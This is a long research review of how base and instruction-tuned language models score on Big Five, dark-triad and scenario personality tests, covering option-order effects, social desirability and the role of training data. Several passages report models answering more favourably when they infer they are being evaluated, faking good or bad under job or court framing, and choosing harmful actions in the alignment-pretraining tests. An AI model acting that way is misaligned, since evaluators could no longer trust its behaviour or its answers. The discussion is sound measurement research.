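The larger base Llama model stayed close to 55% regardless of the respondent or question. Its tuned version leaned strongly towards "yes" or "no", usually in the right direction. This repeats the pattern of the census experiment in newer models that were given a great deal of information about the respondent. The base models did worse than always giving the majority's answer, which would be right 61.6% of the time. That counts against the idea that base models only need more context, though the prompts were formatted as a chat, which suits tuned models.

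The base OLMo model answered "no" every time. These prompts did not list any options to shuffle, so adjusting for order cannot remove this kind of preference. However, OLMo did not always answer "no" when Haller and colleagues supplied fewer examples, so the preference depended on the length of the prompt.

Tuning can also make a model more sensitive to order. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 30 open models through 741 stages of training. It studied whether models give in to users, and also recorded how the order of two answers affected judgements about whether an action was "wrong" or "acceptable". The measure is the probability of "wrong" in one order minus its probability in the other.

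In nearly every model, the difference averaged close to zero over 240 short stories, but it was often large on individual stories, positive for some and negative for others. Its standard deviation across stories was typically about 0.10, but it reached 0.56 in OLMo-3 7B Instruct. During that model's training, the standard deviation rose from 0.31 to 0.50 at the preference-training step. In the 32-billion-parameter version, it was only 0.09. In Apertus 8B, the strong dependence on order had already begun during pretraining.

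The order of the options can therefore affect answers even when the average bias is small, so researchers have to check each item. The prompt format also matters. OLMo-3 7B Instruct's figure dropped from 0.56 to 0.26 when the prompt used the model's own chat format instead of plain speaker names.

The best models are much less sensitive to option order when a question has a right answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the options of law school admission questions changed between 0.5% and 6.2% of frontier models' answers, compared with 25% to 30% for small models. When a model is nearly certain of one option, order can shift little probability to the others. But a high score on a law test is little evidence of how certain a model is about a questionnaire item such as "tends to be quiet".

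### Reversing a five-point scale

The five options of a personality item can be arranged in 120 ways, but almost all of these produce a jumbled scale that real questionnaires rarely use. A model's response to such a scale might reflect the odd arrangement more than any ordinary effect of order. *Stance Drift* (2026) follows the usual survey practice of listing the options from one end of the scale to the other and repeating the test in reverse order.

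Averaging over the two orders cancels any preference for particular places in the list, not just a preference for one end. If a model ignores the statement and picks the option in place j with probability $q_j$, its average score is $\sum_j j\,q_j$ when the list starts with "strongly disagree" and $\sum_j (6-j)\,q_j$ when it starts with "strongly agree". The mean of the two is exactly 3, whatever the probabilities. If the average over both orders is not 3, something besides position influenced the answer. The gap between the two orders measures the strength of the position effect.

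This assumes that the digits stay in place when the options are reversed, so "1" always labels the first option. Schelb and colleagues reversed a depression questionnaire this way and then converted the answers back, as when scoring a reverse-keyed item. If the digits move with the options instead, so that "5" still means "strongly agree" at the top of the list, a tendency to answer "4" pushes towards agreement in both orders and does not cancel out. Song and colleagues had the models reply with the words of the option, such as "Somewhat like me", instead of a digit.

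A model may also favour answers that express agreement, regardless of the statement. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compares forward- and reverse-keyed items, which can reveal this tendency even though reversing the order of the answer options cannot.

Position effects are common on ordered scales. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) gave nine tuned models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, and repeated each version of a question 25 times. All nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. Larger models gave more stable answers. Across all the changes to questions and options, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often gave identical distributions of answers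 for over half of the questions, while a Llama model with 1 billion parameters did so for fewer than 5%. Longer scales made most models' answers less stable.

The experiment that found a preference for the last option doesn't really conflict with the one that found A-bias, because the two used different models and labels and differed in whether the options had a natural order. *GYROval* (2026), which reviews this literature, concludes that the size of option bias is well established but its direction is disputed, and that the bias varies from model to model. It also notes that telling a model that the options are in random order does not remove the bias. A researcher therefore has to measure the bias in each model and can't assume that it favors the first or the last option.

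Reversal is also a weak test because the middle option stays in the middle. *QSTN* reports that 67% of models chose the middle category significantly more often on a five-point scale, and 89% on an eleven-point scale. On a five-point scale, a model that always picked the middle option would pass the reversal test perfectly and score 3 on every trait. A meaningful score therefore requires more than identical answers in both orders.

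### What census questions leave open

The standard census prompt described nobody, so an even split between "male" and "female" is the right prediction. The base models were wrong to split just as evenly on whether the person had recently given birth, because general knowledge points clearly to "No". The experiment shows that they made little use of such knowledge in this format, but it did not test whether they lean towards any personality.

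Demographic questions are also an awkward test for tuned models. An assistant has no income or marital status, and its training may not have given it a stable answer to questions about them. It may well have learned to describe itself as patient or curious, so it could answer a personality item more consistently than a question about its age.

The measure Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report, normalised entropy, is also too coarse to rule out a modest personality profile. It equals 1 when the probabilities are spread evenly across the options. Suppose a model's adjusted probabilities on a five-point item rise in equal steps from 0.10 for "strongly disagree" to 0.30 for "strongly agree". The normalised entropy is 0.96, which would look practically the same as 1 on a graph. But the average answer is 3.5, half a point above the middle of the scale, which would be a noticeable difference in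 a personality profile.

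## What profile appears after tuning?

To find a model's default profile, the prompt must not describe who is answering. *The Personality Illusion* gave 18 models, including six matched pairs, the BFI and a self-regulation questionnaire, which asks how well someone manages their thoughts, emotions and behaviour in pursuit of a goal. Instead of the biography that Serapio-García and colleagues used, each prompt opened with "You are a helpful assistant", "Respond to instructions" or no instruction. Across these openings and several sampling temperatures, each model produced 27 outputs per item.

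*The Personality Illusion* reports that the tuned models scored higher than their base versions on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. Plots of the individual models also show higher self-regulation after tuning. Scores varied less on five of the six scales. The correlations between scales also became more like those in people, with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness tending to rise and fall together and neuroticism moving in the opposite direction.

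The rise in openness is the least certain of these changes. Few of the BFI's openness items are reverse-keyed, so a model that becomes more inclined to agree scores higher on openness regardless of the items' content. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024), which compares four matched pairs on a scenario-based test, also reports a conflicting result for openness. The fall in neuroticism is harder to explain by a stronger tendency to agree, which would have raised the score because five of the eight neuroticism items are forward-keyed.

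The base and tuned models also received different prompts (the base models' prompt ended in "My rating is"), so some of the difference in their responses may come from the wording.

### How large is the change?

The researchers measured the change with a logistic regression that uses trait scores to predict whether a set of answers came from a base or a tuned model. The coefficient for openness was 1.48, which is a change in the logarithm of the odds. With the other scores fixed, each additional standard deviation of openness multiplies the odds that the answers came from a tuned model by $e^{1.48}$, or about 4.4. This would raise an even chance to about 81%. The paper instead reads the coefficient as a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations between the two groups, which a logistic coefficient does not measure.

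The gap between the average scores is a separate quantity, and the coefficient only determines it under strong assumptions. Suppose openness were the only predictor, half the answers came from tuned models, and both groups had normally distributed scores with the same spread. If the averages differ by g standard deviations of the whole sample, the coefficient is

$$\beta = \frac{g}{1 - g^2/4}$$

A coefficient of 1.48 would then correspond to a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations. This figure is only an illustration, because the real regression had several predictors and the spread of the scores changed with tuning. When traits correlate, the regression can also attribute a difference that several share to just one of them, so a trait with a small coefficient may still have changed a good deal.

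The paper gives the reduction in variability as 40 to 45% in the text but 60 to 66% in a figure caption. A mix-up between standard deviation and variance could explain most of this discrepancy, because a 40 to 45% reduction in standard deviation is a 64 to 70% reduction in variance. The researchers' summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives no percentage and describes the self-reports of trained models as "more stable, more internally consistent, and more socially desirable".

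However large the reduction in variability is, part of it may come from averages moving toward the ends of the scale. If a model's answers to an item average m on a scale from 1 to 5, their variance can't exceed (m − 1)(5 − m). This limit is 4 when the average is 3, but only 1.75 when the average is 4.5. Post-training also tends to concentrate probability on fewer tokens whatever the subject, which makes repeated samples more alike at the same temperature. Lower variability is therefore consistent with a settled profile but isn't enough to establish one.

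Six pairs is also a small sample. Taking 27 outputs per item makes each model's average more precise, but it adds no information about how post-training affects other models. If tuning had no systematic effect and each pair were equally likely to move either way on a trait, all six would move in the same direction about 3% of the time, and at least five would do so about 22% of the time. The pairs are not fully independent, because several of the models belong to the Llama and Qwen families. The study also left out reasoning models. Overall, the study provides better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

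### How much of the profile is simply human?

Other matched pairs changed in the same direction. Serapio-García and colleagues gave the BFI and the IPIP-NEO to base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral 8x7B. On both questionnaires, the tuned versions scored higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism. The prompts gave base and tuned models the same biographies, so the biographies can't explain the difference.

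Larger Flan-PaLM models also had more favourable BFI profiles. Median neuroticism fell from 2.75 in the 8-billion-parameter model to 2.38 in the 540-billion-parameter model, and the medians of the other four traits rose. The FLAN tasks used to tune these models contain little about how an assistant should come across, so training on human preferences for pleasant replies is unlikely to be the only source of a favourable profile.

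Comparing a tuned model only with its base version is a poor way to measure flattery. Random answers average about 3 on every trait, but people's answers do not. A model that went from answering at random to answering like an ordinary person would therefore score higher on openness and agreeableness even if its answers were not flattering. To distinguish this change from flattery, a researcher also has to compare the tuned model with people.

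Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, provide figures for the second comparison. Before their main experiments, they gave the BFI to three OpenAI models 20 times each with no assigned personality, and set the averages beside published human scores. The last column converts GPT-5's distance from the human average into standard deviations of the human scores:

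| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People (standard deviation) | GPT-5 compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 (0.66) | +1.1 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 (0.73) | +1.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 (0.90) | −0.1 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 (0.72) | +0.8 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 (0.88) | −1.1 |

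Random answers would give an openness score of 3, and GPT-5 scores 4.69. The average person scores more than halfway from 3 to GPT-5's score. GPT-5 differs from people more clearly on neuroticism. People average almost exactly 3, so GPT-5's low score is farther from the human average than random answers would be. The models describe themselves as considerably calmer than most people describe themselves.

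GPT-4o and GPT-5 score about the same as the average person on extraversion, although people generally regard it as desirable. This doesn't fit the idea that tuned models simply choose the most flattering answer. The models score as curious, orderly, kind and calm but not especially outgoing, which seems closer to what people want in an assistant than to what makes someone popular.

OpenAI has not released base versions of these models, so the table can't show what post-training contributed. Sakai and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned socially desirable ways of answering from their training data. Differences between runs were small compared with differences between people, which they take as a sign of a stable personality. As with GPT-3, these are different kinds of variation, and repeated runs of one model don't measure how much models differ from each other.

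### Do models differ from one another?

Zierahn and colleagues addressed that question with a much larger sample. They first assessed the content validity of five Big Five inventories, meaning whether the items are relevant to what the test should measure and cover it adequately. The original items, written for people, had insufficient content validity for language models, but adapted items could reach a sufficient level. The researchers then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families.

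Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. The five traits were also less distinct than they are in people. Four of them had correlations of at least 0.92, which means that any two shared at least about 85% of their variance and the second score added little to the first. Direct comparisons between base and instruction-tuned versions suggested that tuning systematically shifted scores towards socially desirable traits.

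Given these near-perfect correlations, matching the direction of human correlations, as models do in *The Personality Illusion*, is weak evidence of a human-like personality structure. In people, the desirable traits tend to correlate positively with one another and negatively with neuroticism, but the correlations are mostly modest. Many kind people are disorganised, for example. A model that rated each statement by how good it sounds would produce correlations with the same signs, but much stronger.

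If four of the traits are almost one score, then higher openness and higher agreeableness after tuning are largely one finding measured twice.

The 3% figure also puts a rough limit on the effect of tuning, because any gap between base and tuned models is part of the variation between models. If a share f of the models are tuned and their average score differs from that of the base models by g standard deviations, the gap accounts for f(1 − f)g² of the total variance. The largest possible g is then about 0.35 if half the models are base models, and about 0.58 if only a tenth are. This assumes that both analyses use the same scores. The standard deviation covers all variation in the scores, so a modest g could still be a noticeable shift in a model's average.

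Zierahn and colleagues conclude that Big Five scores do not measure anything equivalent to human personality in language models, and that using them to compare or govern models is misleading. The same team had argued in *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) that models' test responses do not fully meet any of six defining characteristics of personality. Neither conclusion rules out a real change during tuning, because scores that do not measure five separate traits can still reflect one broad shift towards favourable answers.

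### The pull towards good answers

Psychologists have long known that social desirability causes this kind of shift in people, who describe themselves as better than they are, especially when they think someone is judging them. Researchers can sometimes compare a person's answers with their behaviour or with reports from friends. It is less clear what a language model's honest answer would be, so studies usually look for changes in its answers when the situation changes but the statements stay the same.

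Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, did this by changing how many items a model saw at once. They split a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches and started a new session for each batch, so the model never saw its earlier answers from other batches. The models are now several generations old, but the experiment shows the effect clearly. GPT-4's profile was fairly ordinary when it saw one item per prompt and much more favourable when it saw 20:

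| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 (downwards) |

The average change was 1.20 human standard deviations. All the models showed some effect. When the number of items per prompt rose from one to ten, the change was 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3 70B Instruct, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2 70B Chat. Newer and larger models generally changed more.

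Salecha and colleagues attribute this to the models inferring that they are being evaluated. Given five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised a personality survey more than 90% of the time, while GPT-3.5 did so 45% of the time. This shows that the models could recognise the test, but not that recognition changed their answers. In a more direct experiment, the researchers told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey. Its answers became more favourable even with a single item, by about as much as when it saw five items without being told.

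A tuned model may also choose the neutral option when a statement such as "worries a lot" appears on its own, because the statement hardly applies to it. A page of such statements makes it clearer that the task is to describe somebody, and the model can continue the character in its earlier answers. GPT-4's extraversion score of exactly 3.00 with single items fits this explanation, but the experiment wasn't designed to separate it from an effect of evaluation.

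A general tendency to agree can explain at most part of the results. The researchers rewrote the questionnaire so that all items were forward-keyed. If GPT-4 was simply agreeing more, this should have raised its neuroticism score along with the others. The average shift was still 1.15 standard deviations towards the desirable end. With all items reverse-keyed, the shift fell to 0.54, so wording matters too. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference.

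GPT-4's favourable answers were also reliable, with a Cronbach's alpha above 0.8 for each trait. A high alpha therefore does not rule out social desirability bias, and may even result from it, since consistently picking the flattering answer also makes answers agree across items.

All the models in this experiment were tuned, so it can't show that post-training creates the effect, but it does help interpret the comparisons of matched pairs. Serapio-García and colleagues showed their models one item at a time, and the prompt in *The Personality Illusion* also contains a single statement. That condition brought out the least social desirability in GPT-4, yet both studies still found a more favourable profile after tuning. The gap between base and tuned models could well be larger when longer questionnaires are shown on one page.

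### Choosing between two good answers

A respondent who rates statements separately can claim every good trait. Forced-choice tests prevent this because the respondent must choose which of two statements describes them better. For example, a test might pair "I keep my promises" with "I enjoy new ideas", which both look good.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built such a test for language models. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable 98 Big Five statements were on a nine-point scale, and compared the ratings with human norms. They then used an optimisation procedure to choose 30 pairs of statements from different traits whose desirability differed by at most 0.18 points. Respondents use a seven-point scale to rate which statement in each pair is more accurate, and by how much.

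Counting which trait wins most often would produce misleading scores, because every win for one trait is a loss for another and all respondents end up with the same total. Okada and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that estimates the trait levels behind the choices. Each statement j has an appeal $\mu_j = a_j\theta$, where θ is the respondent's level on the trait and $a_j$ is how strongly the statement reflects it, with a negative sign for reverse-keyed statements. The answer to a pair depends on the difference

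$$\eta = \frac{\mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{left}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If the wish to look good makes both statements more appealing by the same amount, the difference in appeal doesn't change, so the answer stays the same. The statements in each pair therefore need to be closely matched in desirability.

The researchers tested nine tuned models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model answered as 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression. Under each instruction, it took the paired test and also gave ordinary ratings of the same 60 statements. The researchers measured distortion as the average change in a trait score between the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation of that change across the 50 people.

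With ordinary ratings, the scores moved towards the desirable end in all 45 combinations of model and trait, and every change was statistically significant. With the paired test, only 4 of the 45 changes were significant. The others were not necessarily zero, because with 50 simulated people and a strict correction for multiple tests, a change of up to about half a standard deviation would usually miss significance. Some models also kept a noticeable distortion. Unlike Salecha and colleagues' study, this one measures effects in standard deviations of the change, so a small shift looks enormous if it is nearly the same for all 50 people.

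Under honest instructions, scores from the paired test generally matched the invented people's true profiles less closely than ordinary ratings did, although most correlations were still 0.50 or above. This may be partly because the paired test had only 30 answers instead of 60. Okada and colleagues recommend ordinary ratings for recovering an assigned persona under honest conditions, and the paired test when there is pressure to look good.

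The choice is harder for a default profile. The experiment measured deliberate faking by models playing someone else, and it included no base models. If a tuned model rates itself as very kind and very organised, the ratings may be inflated, or they may describe its usual replies quite well. Having it choose between two desirable statements does little to show which is true, because a respondent high in both qualities can make the same choice as one moderate in both.

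The paired format could show whether tuning favours some good qualities over others. GPT-5's high conscientiousness and average extraversion suggest that it might. If base models and their tuned versions took the test, and the tuned versions consistently chose statements about being organised over equally desirable ones about being sociable, a general tendency to give flattering answers would not explain the result. Researchers would also have to show the base models every pair of statements in both orders.

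## Do dark-triad and scenario tests find a profile in base models?

On a Big Five questionnaire, agreeing with most statements and choosing flattering answers often push scores in the same direction. On the SD-3 they mostly have opposite effects. Few of its statements are flattering, so agreeing with all of them makes a model look manipulative and callous, while choosing flattering answers makes it look harmless.

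Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*, gave the SD-3 to the base GPT-3 and to several tuned models. For each statement, they put the five answer options in all 120 possible orders, sampled three written answers per order and averaged the 360 scores.

| Respondent | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 3.13 | 3.02 | 2.93 |
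| InstructGPT (tuned) | 3.54 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4 (tuned) | 3.19 | 3.37 | 1.85 |
| People (average of ten studies) | 2.96 | 2.97 | 2.09 |

Li and colleagues found that almost every score exceeded the human average and concluded that language models show dark personality patterns. This comparison is misleading for GPT-3, whose three scores all lie within 0.13 of the middle of the scale, the score expected from random answers. People score well below the middle on psychopathy, so random answers would also make GPT-3 look more psychopathic than people.

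InstructGPT's answers did depend on the content of the statements. It scored higher than GPT-3 on Machiavellianism and narcissism but lower on psychopathy. A stronger tendency to agree could explain the rise in Machiavellianism, a scale with no reverse-keyed items, but it can't explain the fall in psychopathy. The psychopathy scale includes statements about taking revenge and being mean to others, which a model trained to be harmless would probably reject. The two models aren't closely matched, because OpenAI built this version of InstructGPT on a later base model than the original GPT-3.

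More recent tuned models score lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism than those in the table, but not lower than GPT-4 on psychopathy. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) reports averages of 2.73 for Machiavellianism, 2.65 for narcissism and 2.16 for psychopathy before its researchers fine-tuned the models to show stronger dark-triad traits. The paper calls the original models "base models", but they had already gone through ordinary post-training, so these averages don't describe pretrained-only models.

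### From 71 statements to 8,000 situations

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* introduced TRAIT, a test that asks models to choose what to do in a scenario instead of describing themselves. The paper first tested existing questionnaires on eight tuned models. The models refused to answer 54% of the BFI items and 46% of the SD-3 items in free text, and 31% and 28% in a multiple-choice format. Reversing the answer options changed about 62% of the answers on the BFI and the IPIP-NEO and 67% on the SD-3. For one tuned version of Mistral 7B, the reversal changed the answer to every BFI item under two of the three prompts, which would happen if the model always picked the first option or always picked the last.

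To build the new test, the developers had GPT-4 expand the 44 BFI items and 27 SD-3 items into 1,600 more specific descriptions, 200 for each of the eight traits. For each description, they drew 20 everyday situations from a large database of commonsense knowledge. GPT-4 picked the five most relevant and turned each into a short scenario with a question. This produced 8,000 questions, or 1,000 per trait.

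For example, "I'm outgoing and sociable" became "I prefer sociable hobbies to quiet, solitary ones". In one of the resulting scenarios, someone who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walks less peaceful, and asks what to do. Two of the four options suit someone high in extraversion, such as continuing the social walks, and two suit someone low in it, such as walking alone. Two reviewers with psychology training sorted options into "high" and "low" for a sample of 200 items and got 97.5% right.

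Using several situations matters because a single general statement may reveal little about how a respondent would act. On agreeableness and extraversion, models often gave high-trait answers in two or three of the five situations written for the same description. Their answers on narcissism were more uniform.

With TRAIT, refusals fell to about 3% in free text and almost zero in multiple choice. Swapping the high and low options still changed about 34% of the Big Five answers and 28% of the dark-triad answers. Random answering would change half of them, so option order still influenced the answers considerably. None of these checks included base models.

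To score the models, they read the probabilities of the letters A to D in two arrangements, one with the high-trait options at A and C and the other with them at B and D. They averaged each option's probability over the two arrangements and counted the most probable option as the model's answer. The score is the percentage of questions on which the model's answer was a high-trait option, so chance is 50. If a model's probabilities depended only on the letters, the high and low options would tie, and tiny differences would decide each answer.

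This method measures how often a model leans one way but not how strongly. Suppose a model gives each low-psychopathy option a probability of 0.26 and each high-psychopathy option 0.24 on every question. The options are almost equally likely, yet the model's psychopathy score is 0. A base model can therefore have an extreme TRAIT score even if its adjusted responses are nearly uniform, as they were in the census experiment.

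### Some base models already lean one way

The paper's list of checkpoints confirms that its Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2B, OLMo 7B and Mistral 7B v0.1 are base models. The table gives each base model's score and then its tuned counterpart's, averaged over three prompts:

| Base / tuned | Psychopathy | Machiavellianism | Narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B / Instruct | 60 / 39 | 50 / 24 | 55 / 23 |
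| Llama 2 7B / Chat | 48 / 21 | 43 / 30 | 42 / 19 |
| Gemma 2B / Instruct | 46 / 30 | 35 / 19 | 41 / 25 |
| Llama 3 8B / Instruct | 17 / 11 | 21 / 18 | 17 / 12 |
| Mistral 7B / Instruct | 12 / 7 | 23 / 16 | 19 / 13 |

The base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B scored close to chance on psychopathy, but those of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B preferred a low-psychopathy answer on more than 80% of the questions. With 1,000 questions, random answers would seldom fall more than 3 percentage points from 50%. Tuning lowered the psychopathy score by 27 points in Llama 2 but by only 5 or 6 in Llama 3 and Mistral, where it was already low.

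The Mistral comparison pairs a version 0.1 base model with a version 0.2 tuned model, so it is not strictly matched. Mistral 7B SFT, which was tuned from version 0.1, scored even lower on psychopathy, at 2.

The newer models' small drops after tuning are less certain than their lean toward low scores. Under the three prompts, the base Llama 3 scored 6, 13 and 32 on psychopathy, and its tuned version scored 9, 4 and 19. The base model scored slightly lower under the first prompt, and both stayed well below 50. Llama 2 averaged near chance, but its scores were 57, 37 and 51. OLMo Instruct scored 22, 21 and 74, so a psychopathy score from one prompt can be badly misleading.

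Some models that scored near chance on psychopathy scored further from it on other traits. Llama 2 7B scored 76 on conscientiousness and 69 on openness, and Gemma 2B scored 72 and 66. Only OLMo 7B stayed within about 10 points of 50 on every trait.

The TRAIT paper also compares its results with questionnaire scores, rescaled to 0–100. On the SD-3, which asks the model to rate statements about itself, the base Mistral model scored 63 on psychopathy, 67 on Machiavellianism and 70 on narcissism. On TRAIT, which asks it to choose what someone should do, it scored 12, 24 and 19. The model therefore appears to have a dark profile only on the questionnaire.

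A tendency to agree with statements is a likely reason for the high SD-3 scores, since this model also scored 74 on openness and 69 on extraversion on the BFI. The tuned Mistral scored 33 on psychopathy on the SD-3 and 7 on TRAIT. Post-training therefore appears to make a much larger difference on the SD-3 questionnaire than in TRAIT's scenarios, perhaps because it mostly changes how the model responds to statements about itself.

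### Good advice or a good disposition?

A base model may choose the kinder option because it is the more probable advice. TRAIT's scenarios usually end with a person asking what to do. In one, the person asks whether it is okay to destroy someone's business as payback, and the options include talking the matter over and hacking into the business's systems. Replies to such questions in the model's training text probably recommend talking far more often than hacking. Predicting this requires knowledge of how people give advice, which does not by itself show that the model has a character.

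Weaker models may be unable to apply this knowledge in a multiple-choice format. Across eight models, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, correlated at −0.91 with psychopathy scores and 0.92 with agreeableness scores. The eight include GPT-4 and several other tuned models, so the correlations partly reflect tuning. But the two base models with a clear profile are also the most capable of the five base models, which is consistent with near-chance scores reflecting difficulty with the test more than a neutral character.

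The three dark-trait scores also provide less evidence than three independent measures would. In the paper, they correlate at 0.90 to 0.97 in language models, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 in people. A model that recognises and avoids the nasty option will score low on all three.

Scenario scores also depend on the situation described in the prompt. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) gave TRAIT's dark-triad questions to seven tuned models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.3. The baseline prompt included a promise that the answers would stay private. Other prompts placed the test in a job application or a court evaluation, with reasons to look good or bad. Most models lowered their dark-triad scores when they had a reason to look good and raised them when they had a reason to look bad. The job setting usually had the larger effect, and psychopathy changed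 less consistently than the other two traits. TRAIT avoids direct self-description, but its scores are still open to the same pressures as tests that rely on it.

### Openness and extraversion after tuning

The Big Five results differ from the self-report studies on several traits:

| Base / tuned | Openness | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B / Instruct | 57 / 62 | 56 / 44 | 40 / 33 |
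| Llama 2 7B / Chat | 69 / 60 | 55 / 47 | 34 / 39 |
| Gemma 2B / Instruct | 66 / 70 | 55 / 42 | 29 / 32 |
| Llama 3 8B / Instruct | 75 / 58 | 48 / 35 | 22 / 36 |
| Mistral 7B / Instruct | 71 / 49 | 41 / 32 | 18 / 36 |

Extraversion fell in every pair. The paper describes openness as falling too, but it rose slightly in OLMo and Gemma. Neuroticism rose in four of the five pairs, but a summary table in the paper gives an average fall of 4.5 points, so the direction probably depends on which models and prompts the average includes. Agreeableness and conscientiousness mostly rose, as they do on questionnaires.

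*The Personality Illusion* found higher self-reported openness after tuning. A stronger tendency to agree with statements on the BFI could explain part of the conflict with TRAIT, which offers no statement to agree with. The starting points also differ, because base models tend to score near the middle on questionnaires, but Llama 3 8B began at 75 on TRAIT and so had more room to fall. The conflict doesn't appear in every model. Mistral's openness fell on both tests, with a slight drop from 74 to 70 on the BFI.

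The content of the scenarios seems at least as important. In one extraversion question, a person with a crucial deadline the next day asks whether to go to a fashionable show. Both high-extraversion options are to go. GPT-4 chose staying home to work, which is sensible advice but lowers its extraversion score. An assistant can describe itself as curious and sociable and still give other people cautious advice. If tuning makes that advice more cautious, it should lower extraversion scores on TRAIT, and perhaps also lower openness and raise neuroticism. Testing this would require scenarios in which the outgoing option is no riskier than the quiet one.

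### Which stage of post-training matters?

TRAIT reports how Llama 2 7B's trait scores changed over two stages of further training. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, produced Tulu 2 7B SFT. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trained that model directly on pairs of better and worse replies to produce Tulu 2 7B DPO. After fine-tuning, psychopathy fell by 49.8 points, agreeableness rose by 22.9 and extraversion fell by 22.9. DPO then changed no trait by more than 2.7 points.

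Those figures come from the first of the three prompts. Averaged over all three, psychopathy scores fell from 48 to 13, and agreeableness scores still rose by about 23 points. Preference training again made little difference, so the paper's conclusion holds for this model.

Preference training can change a model's profile considerably, and not always in a flattering direction. Zephyr 7B, which is Mistral 7B SFT with preference training added, scored 40 on neuroticism, compared with 23 before that training. Its neuroticism score rose under every prompt. Openness fell from 65 to 56, and psychopathy rose from 2 to 9.

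The developers attribute the difference between the stages to the data. They trained a classifier on TRAIT and used it to label the training texts for Tulu 2 by trait and level. For seven of the eight traits, the score moved towards whichever level was more common in the fine-tuning data. Random guesses would get at least seven directions right about 3.5% of the time, or more often if the traits move together.

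The sizes of the changes fit the explanation poorly. Low-openness texts outnumbered high-openness ones by 31 percentage points, but openness fell by 8. The gap for psychopathy was about a quarter of a point, yet psychopathy fell by 50. The preference data looked balanced, but the classifier compared two replies to the same request. Such replies often share a topic and could easily receive the same label. These results are better evidence that fine-tuning has some influence than that a model absorbs the average personality of its training texts.

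### Changing only the pretraining data

If base models can have a profile, different pretraining data should be able to change it. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued pretraining the base Llama 3 8B on eleven mixtures of text, such as legal documents, classic literature or technical forums. Each source in a mixture contributed about 69 million tokens. They then gave the original model and the eleven variants a Big Five test of about 1,000 items, rated from 1 to 5.

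The original model scored between 3.07 and 3.33 on the five traits, and the variants scored between 2.75 and 3.46. The largest change was a 0.42-point fall in extraversion. Wang, Zhuang and Liu conclude that exposure to a domain produces a stable personality profile, and they explain individual profiles by features of the texts. For example, they link the mathematical variant's high agreeableness (3.14, compared with 3.07 for the original) to the cooperative "we" of mathematical writing.

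These differences are hard to distinguish from noise. If a respondent picks each rating from 1 to 5 equally often, the standard deviation of the ratings is

$$\sqrt{\frac{5^2-1}{12}} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$$

The original model's standard deviations were between 1.32 and 1.44. If each trait has about 200 items, the average of random ratings with that spread has a standard error of 0.10, and the difference between two models' averages has a standard error of 0.14. The change of 0.07 in agreeableness is well within that error.

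A few changes are about three times the standard error, but most of those involve extraversion or neuroticism, where the original model's score was relatively high. The eleven variants averaged 3.03 on extraversion and differed from one another by about as much as random answering would produce. Some effects may be real, such as the conscientiousness score of 3.46 in the variant trained on medical papers and Wikipedia. Repeating the training runs and reversing the answer options would help to test this. The original base model also scored 86 on conscientiousness and 72 on agreeableness on TRAIT, so a scenario test may find a profile even when a self-report test does not.

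Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used scenarios and controlled the training data much more fully. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then about 50 billion tokens in midtraining, the final stage before post-training. One model was trained on ordinary data and another on data with most discussion of AI removed. The researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training text, to the data for the other two. One model's documents described AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AI systems behaving badly.

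Midtraining included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so these base models had been trained on the answer format. In the researchers' own test, each prompt described the model as an AI and offered an acceptable and a harmful action. The ordinary model chose the harmful action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the positive documents, 51% for the one trained with the negative documents and 31% for the one trained on the filtered data.

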